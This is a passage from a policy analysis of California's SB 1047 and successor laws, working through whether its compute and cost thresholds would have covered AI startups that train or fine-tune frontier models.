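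The public record from the time does not support the claim either. Cottier and colleagues found no publicly announced training run more expensive than GPT-4's, at $40 million. At cloud prices, training GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra might have cost nearly $100 million or more, but OpenAI and Google were not early-stage startups, and neither model had used 10^26 FLOP.

Some unusually well-funded young companies provide a better test. Inflection AI announced a $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023. That November, it reported training Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP, which is about $10 million at the reference price. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2, both from the summer of 2024, took 2.1×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP to train. At the same price, that is $21 million and $30 million. If companies like these were well below the thresholds, early-stage startups could not have been exceeding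 them routinely.

Andreessen Horowitz's own letter also supports this. In an argument about fine-tuning, the firm counted "at least three" existing models above 3×10^25 FLOP: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. The bill applied the $100 million floor to each model separately. The firm may have meant a startup's total spending on training over several years, which probably did reach $100 million at some startups.

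Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the leading models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They concluded that only the best-funded organisations could afford such models, which suggests that fewer startups would train them.

### Was Wiener right that the bill did not cover startups?

On 1 July 2024, Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that models costing more than $100 million to train meant "only large labs, not startups". He was equally categorical in his August letter to Lofgren.

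SB 1047 had no exemption based on a company's age, headcount or revenue, so Andreessen Horowitz was right that it had no "carve out for startups". A year-old company with a dozen employees would have been a developer if it trained a large enough model. In AGORA's copy of the bill, even an individual could be a developer.

The campaign for the bill used more careful wording on its website, where *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* states that "the vast majority of startups are not covered by the bill". This was correct, because most AI startups did not train large models at all, and those that did were generally far below the thresholds. Wiener used similar wording in August, when he told Lofgren that the $100 million threshold excluded "the vast majority of AI developers".

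His broader statement holds as a prediction if "startup" means a company without much money, because such a company could not afford a covered model. But people in Silicon Valley also use the word for young private companies that have raised billions of dollars, and one of these soon passed both thresholds.

### Companies that have since passed the thresholds

xAI was about two years old when it released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in Epoch's data to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is 4.6×10^26, which costs $460 million at the reference price. Grok-3 would have passed the cost floor unless the price of 10^26 FLOP had fallen below about $22 million when its training began. Under SB 1047, xAI would almost certainly have been the developer of a covered model. It was a startup by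 age, but it had raised billions of dollars and built one of the world's largest computing clusters.

Its next model, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP and was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. The only other numerical estimate above 10^26 in the mid-2025 list was 1.5×10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch labelled that estimate speculative and thought the true figure was probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, so the model could have been above or below the threshold.

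Better evidence about Anthropic came in December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less. His statement appears in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. McCandlish clarified that the figure included training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since McCandlish had said only "most".

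The statement implies that SB 1047's definition would have missed many of the best models of 2026 if the bill had become law unchanged. It also undermines a simple 2025 forecast from Epoch, which projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Anthropic evidently accounts for a smaller share of that total than its position in the industry would suggest.

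OpenAI and Google have not published comparable figures, but they could easily afford a covered run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, seventeen times as much as two years earlier. At 40 percent utilisation, a fleet of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. But a company's total capacity is a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model, since much of it goes to serving users and running experiments. Transformer reported that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 chips, a large share of what OpenAI had when the article appeared.

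xAI has passed both thresholds, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably have too. None is a small startup. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No company with a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP is small in staff, revenue and funding all at once.

But a company with few employees and little revenue can still have a lot of funding. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September with about ten employees and no product. If it had spent $150 million of that to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, it would have had the same duties under SB 1047 as Google would for such a model.

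### Revenue tests in later laws

Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, treats such companies differently. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. That total expressly includes the developer's later fine-tuning and similar training, which SB 1047 had left to interpretation. SB 53 sets no minimum training cost.

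SB 53 reserves its main duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version set the figure at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis of that version that the revenue test was meant to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. Frontier developers below the limit must still publish basic information about a new frontier model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state.

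New York made a similar change. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act follows California in applying its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

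Suppose a company with twenty employees, $1 billion from investors and almost no revenue trains a model using 3×10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $300 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would each have imposed all their duties on the company. Under SB 53, it has only the lighter duties, and the amended RAISE Act also exempts it from the main ones. It would lose this protection in California if a large corporation controlled it, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies. xAI, for example, merged in March 2025 with the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million.

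A revenue test can also cover companies that SB 1047 would have left out. If a large company trained a model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP after the cost had fallen to $90 million, it would have all of SB 53's duties, although it would have had none for that model under SB 1047.

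## Testing a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model

Most AI startups build on a model that another company trained, and some fine-tune it. From June 2024, SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which applied to these startups instead of the $100 million threshold. Under the final text, a startup that fine-tuned someone else's model had a developer's duties only if that model was itself covered, the startup's fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP, and the computing power for it cost more than $10 million.

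### Was the base model covered?

The rule applied to a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model", so it did not cover a startup that adapted an uncovered one. As far as anyone knew, this exempted every such startup in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm that summarised the bill after it passed, thought the compute threshold was probably above the large models then in use but not the next generation. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so anyone could have fine-tuned it without acquiring duties under the bill. The first model known to have passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold, Grok-3, came out five months after the veto.

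A company might also take an uncovered model and train it further until the total passed 10^26 FLOP. The final text used "fine-tuning" only for changes to the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one, so this would not have counted. The ordinary thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million would have applied instead, though it was unclear whether the original developer's training counted towards them. If it did, a company starting from Llama 3.1 405B would have needed to add about 6.2×10^25 FLOP, which would cost $62 million at the reference price of $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. If it did not, the company's own training would have needed to pass both thresholds. Small startups do not spend either amount on adapting a model.

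### How the fine-tuning threshold changed

Until June 2024, the bill left the original developer responsible for its model however much others fine-tuned it. The 8 April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), counted every modified copy as a derivative and excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. Even if a company trained an open-weight model for longer than its creator had, the result would still be a derivative. The creator would have to set up safeguards against the misuse of derivatives. It could not rely on the model being harmless at release because, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, a capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after fine-tuning.

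This suited startups that fine-tuned models but was hard on companies that released them. Transformer reported that when Wiener announced the $100 million floor, he also promised that developers would not be liable for the effects of models that others had significantly fine-tuned. The 5 June text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set the threshold for significant fine-tuning at 25 percent of the FLOP used to train the original model. A model fine-tuned with more than that no longer counted as a derivative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the change under the heading "The Big Fix".

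The percentage had two drawbacks. A startup could not calculate it without knowing how much compute the original developer had used, which many developers keep secret. Also, a model that passed 25 percent did not automatically become a covered model, since it still had to meet the general definition. For example, a company might fine-tune a base model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP using another 4×10^25 FLOP, a third of the original amount. If the original training counted, the total was 1.6×10^26 FLOP and the company could have the duties of a developer. If only the company's own work counted, its model was neither covered nor a derivative, and nobody had the main duties for it.

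The 20 June version replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP and added fine-tuned models to the definition of a covered model. The two thresholds were equal for a base model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. For larger models, the new one was stricter on the company fine-tuning them. With a base model of 10^27 FLOP, the old rule would have allowed 2.5×10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning before responsibility moved to the company, more than eight times the fixed figure.

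The June and July texts set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments added the $10 million floor. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the floor a "permanent" protection for people who work with open models. He explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no government agency could change the dollar figure, although a state agency could change the accompanying compute figure from 2027. The $10 million would also have risen slightly with inflation each year from 2026.

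Press and legal summaries sometimes mentioned only one of the final rule's two conditions, which concerned spending and computing power. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, described an exception for "AI researchers" who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an open-source covered model. The exception applied to anyone who spent less than that, whether or not the model was open. JD Supra's legal overview, *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, defined a developer by the dollar amounts alone and predicted that a "significant number of companies" would qualify. With the compute thresholds included, no company was known to qualify that summer. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a briefing from a supporter of the bill, gave both conditions.

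### Whose fine-tuning counted

Several companies often fine-tune an open-weight model in turn, each starting from the version the previous one published. The July text covered a model created by using 3×10^25 FLOP or more to fine-tune a covered model, but it didn't make clear whether one company had to do all of the fine-tuning.

A company might fine-tune a covered model with 2×10^25 FLOP and release the new weights, and a startup might then add 1.5×10^25 FLOP of its own. Their combined 3.5×10^25 FLOP is above the threshold, though neither reached it alone. On a strict reading of the July text, the startup might have become a developer because of work it had not done and perhaps could not measure. Calvin gave this as the reason for a clarification in August. He wrote that under the new wording, a person could have obligations only if they personally did enough fine-tuning to pass the whole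 threshold.

With a change of a few words, the California Legislature's final text defined a developer as someone who fine-tunes "an existing covered model or covered model derivative" using more than the specified compute and cost. The startup in the example would have begun with a derivative and added 1.5×10^25 FLOP, half the compute threshold, so it would not have been a developer. The new words also closed a possible loophole. An unmodified copy of a covered model was a derivative by definition, so under the earlier wording, a company that downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them could have argued that it had fine-tuned only a derivative.

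People could try to avoid a rule that applies to each person separately by splitting the work. For example, ten companies could each do a tenth of a large fine-tuning run and pass the weights along. Calvin expected ordinary common-law principles to prevent this. The bill also defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would have let a court treat the ten companies as one developer.

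### Working out the compute and the cost

At the reference price, 3×10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so a company that spent $10 million on fine-tuning would have used only a third of the compute threshold. Because the final text required fine-tuning to meet both the compute threshold and the $10 million cost floor, the cost floor had no effect at 2024 prices. It would have mattered only if the price of computing fell to a third of the reference price or the state lowered the compute threshold.

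A calculation from chip prices gives a similar result. An H100 running at 40 percent utilisation would take about 21 million hours to perform 3×10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour. The rental price would have to fall below 48 cents an hour for the run to cost less than $10 million.

A typical fine-tune might start with an open-weight model that has a trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that training would have taken 1.2×10^26 FLOP and cost $120 million, so the base model is covered. Suppose a startup fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text, roughly the length of several thousand books. This takes 6×10^21 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the fine-tuning threshold, and costs about $6,000. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of data.

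| Tokens used to fine-tune the trillion-parameter model | FLOP | Share of fine-tuning threshold | Cost at reference price | Is the company a developer under the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.2×10^18 | 0.000004% | $1.20 | No |
| 1 billion | 6×10^21 | 0.02% | $6,000 | No |
| 100 billion | 6×10^23 | 2% | $600,000 | No |
| 2 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | $12 million | No |
| 6 trillion | 3.6×10^25 | 120% | $36 million | Yes |

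The company that uses 2 trillion tokens has passed the cost floor but not the compute threshold, so it has no duties. To become a developer, a company would need to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, a quarter of the amount used in its original training. Repeated passes over a smaller dataset would count toward that total, but a startup with a billion tokens would need more than 5,000 passes.

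### Who was responsible for a modified copy

If the startup's fine-tuning stayed below the thresholds, the original developer kept the duties, and its tests and safeguards had to account for derivatives as well as the model itself. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so the developer did not have to be able to shut down a startup's copy.

The startup's position was much easier. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stated that the bill placed no obligations on anyone who was neither a developer nor the operator of a computing cluster, except that a developer's contractors and subcontractors could not retaliate against whistleblowers. That exception would have applied to a startup that a large AI company had hired, for instance to help test a covered model, but not to a startup that had only downloaded one.

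The original developer also could not use a licence to shift its liability to the startup. Both the July and final texts voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. A licence could still forbid certain uses, and other laws still applied to what the startup did with its product.

Once a company passed the thresholds, "responsibility for the model switches over" to it, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new model was no longer a derivative of the old one, and the company had to write its own safety protocol, test the model and hire an auditor. The original developer still had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model.

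The bill required the original developer to vouch for a model's safety under any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original training compute. The committee thought it "not clear that this is possible". According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guide gave 50 to 100 examples as enough to begin changing a model's behaviour, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one sixty-five-millionth of the original data and, in the trillion-parameter example, costs just over a dollar.

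A compute threshold is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone could remove a model's safeguards for a trivial sum, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) objected that developers could not certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards" when others might strip out its protections. This exaggerated the standard, since the July text required only "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August amendments softened this to "reasonable care" and excluded harms that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin's example of an excluded harm was one caused by a malicious user who could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help. But the association was right that the original developer carried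 the risk, which was why critics feared that large companies would stop releasing open models.

A lower threshold would have shifted duties from the original developer to smaller companies after less fine-tuning. If the threshold had been 10^21 FLOP, the startup with the medical text would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit for a $6,000 fine-tune.

### A drafting problem in the final definition

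The August amendment put the $10 million figure in the definition of a covered model, where it worked as intended, and in the definition of a covered model derivative. The second definition included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds" $10 million.

Read literally, this covers a copy fine-tuned for $12 million but not one fine-tuned for $6,000. That part of the definition would have excluded nearly all fine-tuned models, including the cheap modifications that worried the committee. The wording was almost certainly a mistake. The July text did not have the phrase in its definition of a derivative, and the drafters seem to have copied it from the rule for covered models. The sponsors' summary described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced the wording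 in its client summary without comment.

A court could have avoided the problem by reading the cost phrase as describing the threshold rather than the fine-tuning. The phrase would then mean that 3×10^25 FLOP of computing costs more than $10 million, which was true in 2024, and any copy fine-tuned with less computing would be a derivative. Courts also sometimes depart from a literal reading that would defeat a law's evident purpose.

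If the literal reading had prevailed, the original developer could have argued that its duties for derivatives did not cover cheaply fine-tuned copies, but this would not have freed it entirely. Its tests still had to consider "post-training modifications", a term that expressly included fine-tuning, whatever it cost. A copy that a startup had combined with other software still counted as a derivative under a separate part of the definition. And the original model could still have "materially enabled" a harm done by a modified copy.

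The startup would have had no new duties under either reading. A copy would not have become a covered model just because it was not a derivative, and the startup would have been a developer only if its own fine-tuning passed both thresholds.

Falling compute prices could have opened a different gap. If 10^26 FLOP came to cost $20 million, a company could fine-tune a covered model with 4×10^25 FLOP for $8 million. The fine-tuning would cost too little for the new model to be covered, but use too much compute for it to count as a fine-tuned derivative. Unless the model came under another part of the definition, such as the one on combined software, neither the original developer nor the company that fine-tuned it would have had duties under the bill for that model.

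### Andreessen Horowitz's three statements

The venture capital firm's letter of 2 August 2024 contains the most detailed argument that the fine-tuning rule would burden startups. The current version of the bill was then the 3 July text, so the letter has to be judged against that text and not the amendments made two weeks later.

Andreessen Horowitz first disputed Wiener's claim that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, replying that it applied "to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". The firm was right that the bill set no minimum dollar cost for fine-tuning, but it left out the compute threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer if it used 3×10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $30 million at 2024 prices. The threshold therefore excluded anyone spending much less than that at the time, though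 the cost of reaching it might have fallen to $5 million if computing became cheaper. Wiener's figure was true of the base model but not of the company that adapted it. His letter to Lofgren nine days later was more accurate, since it also mentioned derivatives that someone had overhauled at significant expense.

Modifying a covered model did not by itself give a startup duties under the bill, although the firm concluded that the law would apply to everyone who modified one, however slightly. The bill gave its duties to developers, and a developer was a person who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute. The section on enforcement listed violations by developers and by operators of computing clusters, but none by people who merely modified a model. The firm was right that the definition of a derivative included copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", with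 no minimum compute or cost. A startup that connected a covered model to a search engine would therefore have produced a derivative, but this added to the work of the original developer rather than the startup.

The fine-tuning rule covered no known models. The firm listed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4 as already exceeding the rule's threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP. But their developers had trained all three from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 FLOP, which none of them was known to have reached. GPT-4 may not have exceeded even the lower threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

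The firm projected from this count that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year", because the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. But the projection started from the wrong count, since the correct one is zero, and growth in the compute used to train new models does not show how fast startups' fine-tuning will grow.

The projection still points to a weakness in the July text. If the startup with the medical text increased its fine-tuning compute by 4.1 times every year, it would go from 6×10^21 FLOP to the threshold of 3×10^25 in about six years. If the price of computing also halved every year, the run that crossed the threshold would cost about $470,000. Under the July text, assuming nobody had raised the threshold and the base model was covered, the startup would have been a developer with the same duties as the company that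 trained the base model. Under the August text, it would have been exempt because it had spent less than a twentieth of the $10 million floor.

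## Could the thresholds have been lowered later?

In the summer of 2024, SB 1047's thresholds were far above anything small companies were doing. Critics, including Andreessen Horowitz in its letter of 2 August, argued that this might not last, because a state office could lower the thresholds or computing could become cheap enough for ordinary startups to pass them. Both arguments were wrong about startups that trained their own models, since the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The arguments were stronger for startups that fine-tuned covered models, because the 3 July text, which was current when the letter was written, set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

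### What the state could change in each version

The state's powers were in section 11547.6 of the bill, which the drafters rewrote several times.

| Version (2024) | State body | Power over who was covered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, 8 April | Frontier Model Division | None |
| 16 April | Frontier Model Division | Guidance by July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" |
| 5 June | Frontier Model Division | Guidance by July 2026 on relevant "information" |
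| 20 June, 3 July | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Binding regulations setting both compute thresholds, by January 2027 and every year after |
| Final text | Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a nine-member board | The same |

The California Legislature's February text let the Frontier Model Division issue guidance with "more specific requirements" for developers, accredit outside firms to certify compliance, and charge fees. The division could therefore have made the bill more burdensome for developers of covered models, but it could not decide which models were covered. The 8 April text left this unchanged.

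The 16 April text of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was the first to give the Division a role in deciding coverage. It required the Division to issue guidance on thresholds and benchmarks for identifying covered models, and to review that guidance at least every two years. The Division had to consider how much compute developers had used to train covered models with and without hazardous capabilities, as well as similar thresholds in federal law.

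Guidance explains how an office interprets a law but does not change it, so the Division could not have replaced 10^26 FLOP with a lower figure. Its guidance might still have affected small developers through the similar-performance clause, which did not specify the benchmarks or scores that would bring a model under the bill. If the Division had published a list of benchmarks with low qualifying scores, a cautious startup would probably have followed it, and a court might have given it some weight.

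That possibility ended on 5 June, when the drafters deleted the clause. The California Legislature's text of that date still called for guidance, but only on "information relevant to determining" whether a model was covered. For the next two weeks, the bill gave no state body the power to change the thresholds. Midha predicted on 19 June, during this period, that the 10^26 threshold "would quickly expand". Under the bill as it then stood, that could have happened only through advances in technology or a further change to the law.

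### The power added in June

The bill changed again on 20 June, when it adopted a proposal by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to let the Division set new compute thresholds by regulation. In July, the law firm Orrick (2024) described the result as a duty to "annually revise the thresholds for what constitutes a covered model".

The committee expected that the thresholds might need to be raised or lowered. It thought a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause a critical harm, as training data improved and developers designed better systems. It also thought that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be "completely harmless". If models a thousand times larger existed in five years, rigorously testing the smaller ones might make no sense, and the paperwork for them could overwhelm the Division.

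Under the California Legislature's 3 July text, the Division had to issue its first regulations by 1 January 2027 and update them every year. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it adopted a regulation.

The new thresholds had to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". They also had to apply to the models that posed "the greatest risk" of causing or enabling critical harms. In setting them, the Division had to take three things into account:

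- how much compute developers had used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community.

Not all of these factors favoured lower thresholds. The evidence about dangerous models had to come from covered models, which were above the thresholds. A finding that a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP was dangerous would be a weak reason to regulate one trained with 10^24. The main federal threshold in 2024 was also 10^26 FLOP, set by an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the European Union's AI Act used 10^25, as the committee pointed out, and the Division could have cited that as an international standard to justify lowering the training threshold to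 the same level.

### What a lower training threshold would have done

The Division could not change the $100 million cost floor for training. If T is the compute threshold in FLOP, F is the cost floor in dollars and p is the price of one operation, a model trained with C operations was covered only if

C > T and p × C > F

To be covered, the model therefore had to use more operations than both the compute threshold, T, and F/p, the number of operations that the cost floor, F, would buy at a price of p per operation. The Division controlled T, but the statute set F and the market set p. At the reference price of $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, F/p is 10^26 FLOP, the same as the original compute threshold.

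If the Division had cut the training threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the bill still would not have covered a startup that trained a model with slightly more compute than that. The training would have cost about $1 million, a hundredth of the cost floor. At the reference price, the cut would not have brought in any more models, because any training run that costs more than $100 million also uses more than 10^26 FLOP and would already have met the original threshold.

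Lowering the FLOP threshold could have had some effect if computing cost more than the reference price. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so $100 million buys about 7×10^25. The Division could then have extended coverage to models trained with between 7×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Their developers would each have spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, so they are very unlikely to have been small startups.

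Raising the threshold would have mattered more than lowering it. With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the bill would have stopped covering new models that cost less than $1 billion to train at the reference price.

### What a lower fine-tuning threshold would have done

The July version of the bill had no such protection for fine-tuning. From 2027, it would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, regardless of cost, if the fine-tuning used more compute than "a threshold determined by the Frontier Model Division".

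If the Division had cut this threshold to 10^22 FLOP, a company could have become a developer by spending about $10,000, which a startup or even a hobbyist could afford. That would pay for fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens. If the original model was covered, the company would have had all of a developer's duties, including an annual audit from 2028.

The maximum fine for such a company was uncertain. For a first violation, it was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". If that phrase covered only the fine-tuning, the maximum would have been $1,000. If it also covered the original training, which cost $120 million, the maximum would have been about $12 million.

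The committee's reasons for creating the power made a lower fine-tuning threshold more plausible. It noted that a few hundred thousand tokens might be enough to change a model's behaviour, and saw "a clear disconnect" between that amount and the bill's threshold. It expected researchers to learn how much fine-tuning "allows a safe model to become unsafe". If they had found that very little was enough, the Division would have had a scientific reason to set the threshold very low.

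There were also practical reasons not to lower the thresholds very far. A very low threshold would have made thousands of small companies, rather than the original developers, responsible for the models they modified. The Division would have received thousands of certificates, many of them for harmless products. The committee wanted to avoid overwhelming the Division, and it would have been hard to argue that all these models posed the "greatest risk". A cut to 10^22 FLOP was therefore unlikely, but the July text set no minimum that would have ruled it out.

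### Two opposed claims about the state's power

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill set "no requirements or guardrails" for changing the thresholds. The firm said this gave the Division "far too much unchecked discretion", with no guarantee that it would limit its own authority over startups.

The claim about requirements was wrong. The July text set a standard for the new thresholds, listed what the Division had to consider, and put the Division under a board with members from academia, industry and the open-source community. California's general law on regulations would also have applied. It requires agencies to publish proposed regulations and take public comments. A separate state office then reviews each regulation and can reject it if it conflicts with the statute.

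The firm also wrote that the Division could "otherwise amend the definition" of a covered model, but a regulation removing the $100 million floor would have contradicted the statute. The definition for 2027 onward kept that floor and left only the compute figures to the Division. The firm's reading was plausible because a separate section, 11547.6, required the Division to "update the definition" and listed two compute thresholds that the new definition had to contain. A reader could take that list as a minimum.

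Still, most of the limits were weak, since the Division could have consulted every group on the list and then chosen almost any number. It could also charge developers fees, which gave it some reason to cover more of them, although the fees could not exceed its reasonable costs. Only the cost floor strictly limited its power over small companies, and it did not apply to fine-tuning. The firm's worry was therefore justified only for startups that fine-tuned covered models, because the floor protected those that trained their own.

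The committee made the opposite mistake and understated the bill's reach. In the summary of its June analysis, it wrote that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train" and that this threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". That was accurate about training, and any fine-tuned model covered by the bill would have started from a model that cost more than $100 million. But a startup could have taken on a developer's duties by spending much less to fine-tune a model that another company had paid to train.

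Later in the same analysis, the committee was more careful, saying that the Division could not alter "the 'cost' threshold of training a covered model". That was correct and did not cover fine-tuning. Readers who saw only the summary would have received a stronger assurance than the bill gave.

### The August amendments

In August, the drafters removed the Division from the bill and gave its power over the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency. Calvin said they did this in response to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The more important change for startups was the $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning, which protected them from a low compute threshold.

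The final text, as reproduced by AGORA, kept the July version's timetable, nearly the same list of factors, and the rule that the old figures would apply until the agency adopted new ones. But it described the agency's task more narrowly, as updating "both of the following thresholds" in the definition, which made it harder to argue that the agency could rewrite the rest of the definition.

The agency's regulations could not take effect until the Board of Frontier Models approved them. The board grew from five members to nine:

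- a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, all appointed by the Governor and confirmed by the Senate;
- two academics with expertise in AI, appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly;
- two members appointed by the Senate Rules Committee.

Board members could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. The board could block a change to the thresholds by withholding approval. The Future of Life Institute's briefing understated this role by describing the board as advising the agency on thresholds.

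The final August text gave the state more freedom in one respect. The July text had required thresholds that applied to models posing "the greatest risk", which suggested a small group. The August text replaced this with "significant risk", which any number of models might pose, so the agency could more easily have justified a low compute threshold. The two cost floors made this change much less important to small companies.

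The table uses the reference price to show how the July and final texts would have treated several companies after a threshold cut. The fine-tuning examples assume that the original model is covered.

| New threshold | What the company does | Cost | Covered under the July text? | Covered under the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP for training | Trains a model with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | No | No |
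| 10^22 FLOP for fine-tuning | Fine-tunes with slightly more than 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning | Fine-tunes with 1.2×10^25 FLOP | $12 million | Yes | Yes |

Companies that spent between $10 million and $30 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the original threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP, but the final text let the agency bring them in by lowering that threshold. A lower compute threshold would not have affected companies that spent less than $10 million.

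### The argument from growing compute

Even if the state had never changed the thresholds, more companies might have reached them as technology advanced. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument, citing Epoch AI data that showed training compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Fewer than ten models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2021, compared with more than 40 in 2023. The firm also cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little increase in cost. It called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups.

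The letter compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which required a licence to sell powerful computers to some countries. Those rules defined "powerful" by operations per second, and today's smartphones would exceed the old limits. This is a good argument against a threshold based only on computing power, but SB 1047 also set a minimum cost for training. The export rules would not have covered smartphones if they had applied only to machines that also cost millions of dollars.

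The table shows the least a company could spend and still be covered if the price of computing halves every two years, a simple reading of Moore's law. The figures start from the reference price in 2024 and are not adjusted for inflation. They apply only if the state leaves the compute thresholds unchanged.

| Year | Training, with only the 10^26 FLOP threshold | Training, with the $100 million floor | Fine-tuning, July text | Fine-tuning, final text |
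|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 2026 | $50 million | $100 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 2028 | $25 million | $100 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| 2030 | $12.5 million | $100 million | $3.8 million | $10 million |
| 2034 | $3.1 million | $100 million | $0.9 million | $10 million |

If the bill had used only a compute threshold, by 2034 it would have covered a startup that spent a few million dollars on training, much as the firm feared. With the cost floor, cheaper computing instead removed models from the bill's coverage, as Mowshowitz had complained in June. By 2034, a company would have needed more than 3.2×10^27 FLOP to reach the cost floor.

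Falling prices would not have released developers from duties they already had, because the bill used the price of computing when training began.

The argument from cheaper computing was sound for fine-tuning under the July text. The Division's power to change the fine-tuning threshold could have helped startups, because raising it was the only way to offset falling prices without a new law. The August floor removed that need once the price of computing fell to a third of the reference price.

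### Prices, budgets and inflation

Larger budgets, unlike lower prices, could bring new companies under the bill. Much of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the leading models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the same developers' compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the compute each dollar bought grew by a factor of only about 1.7. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different samples of models.

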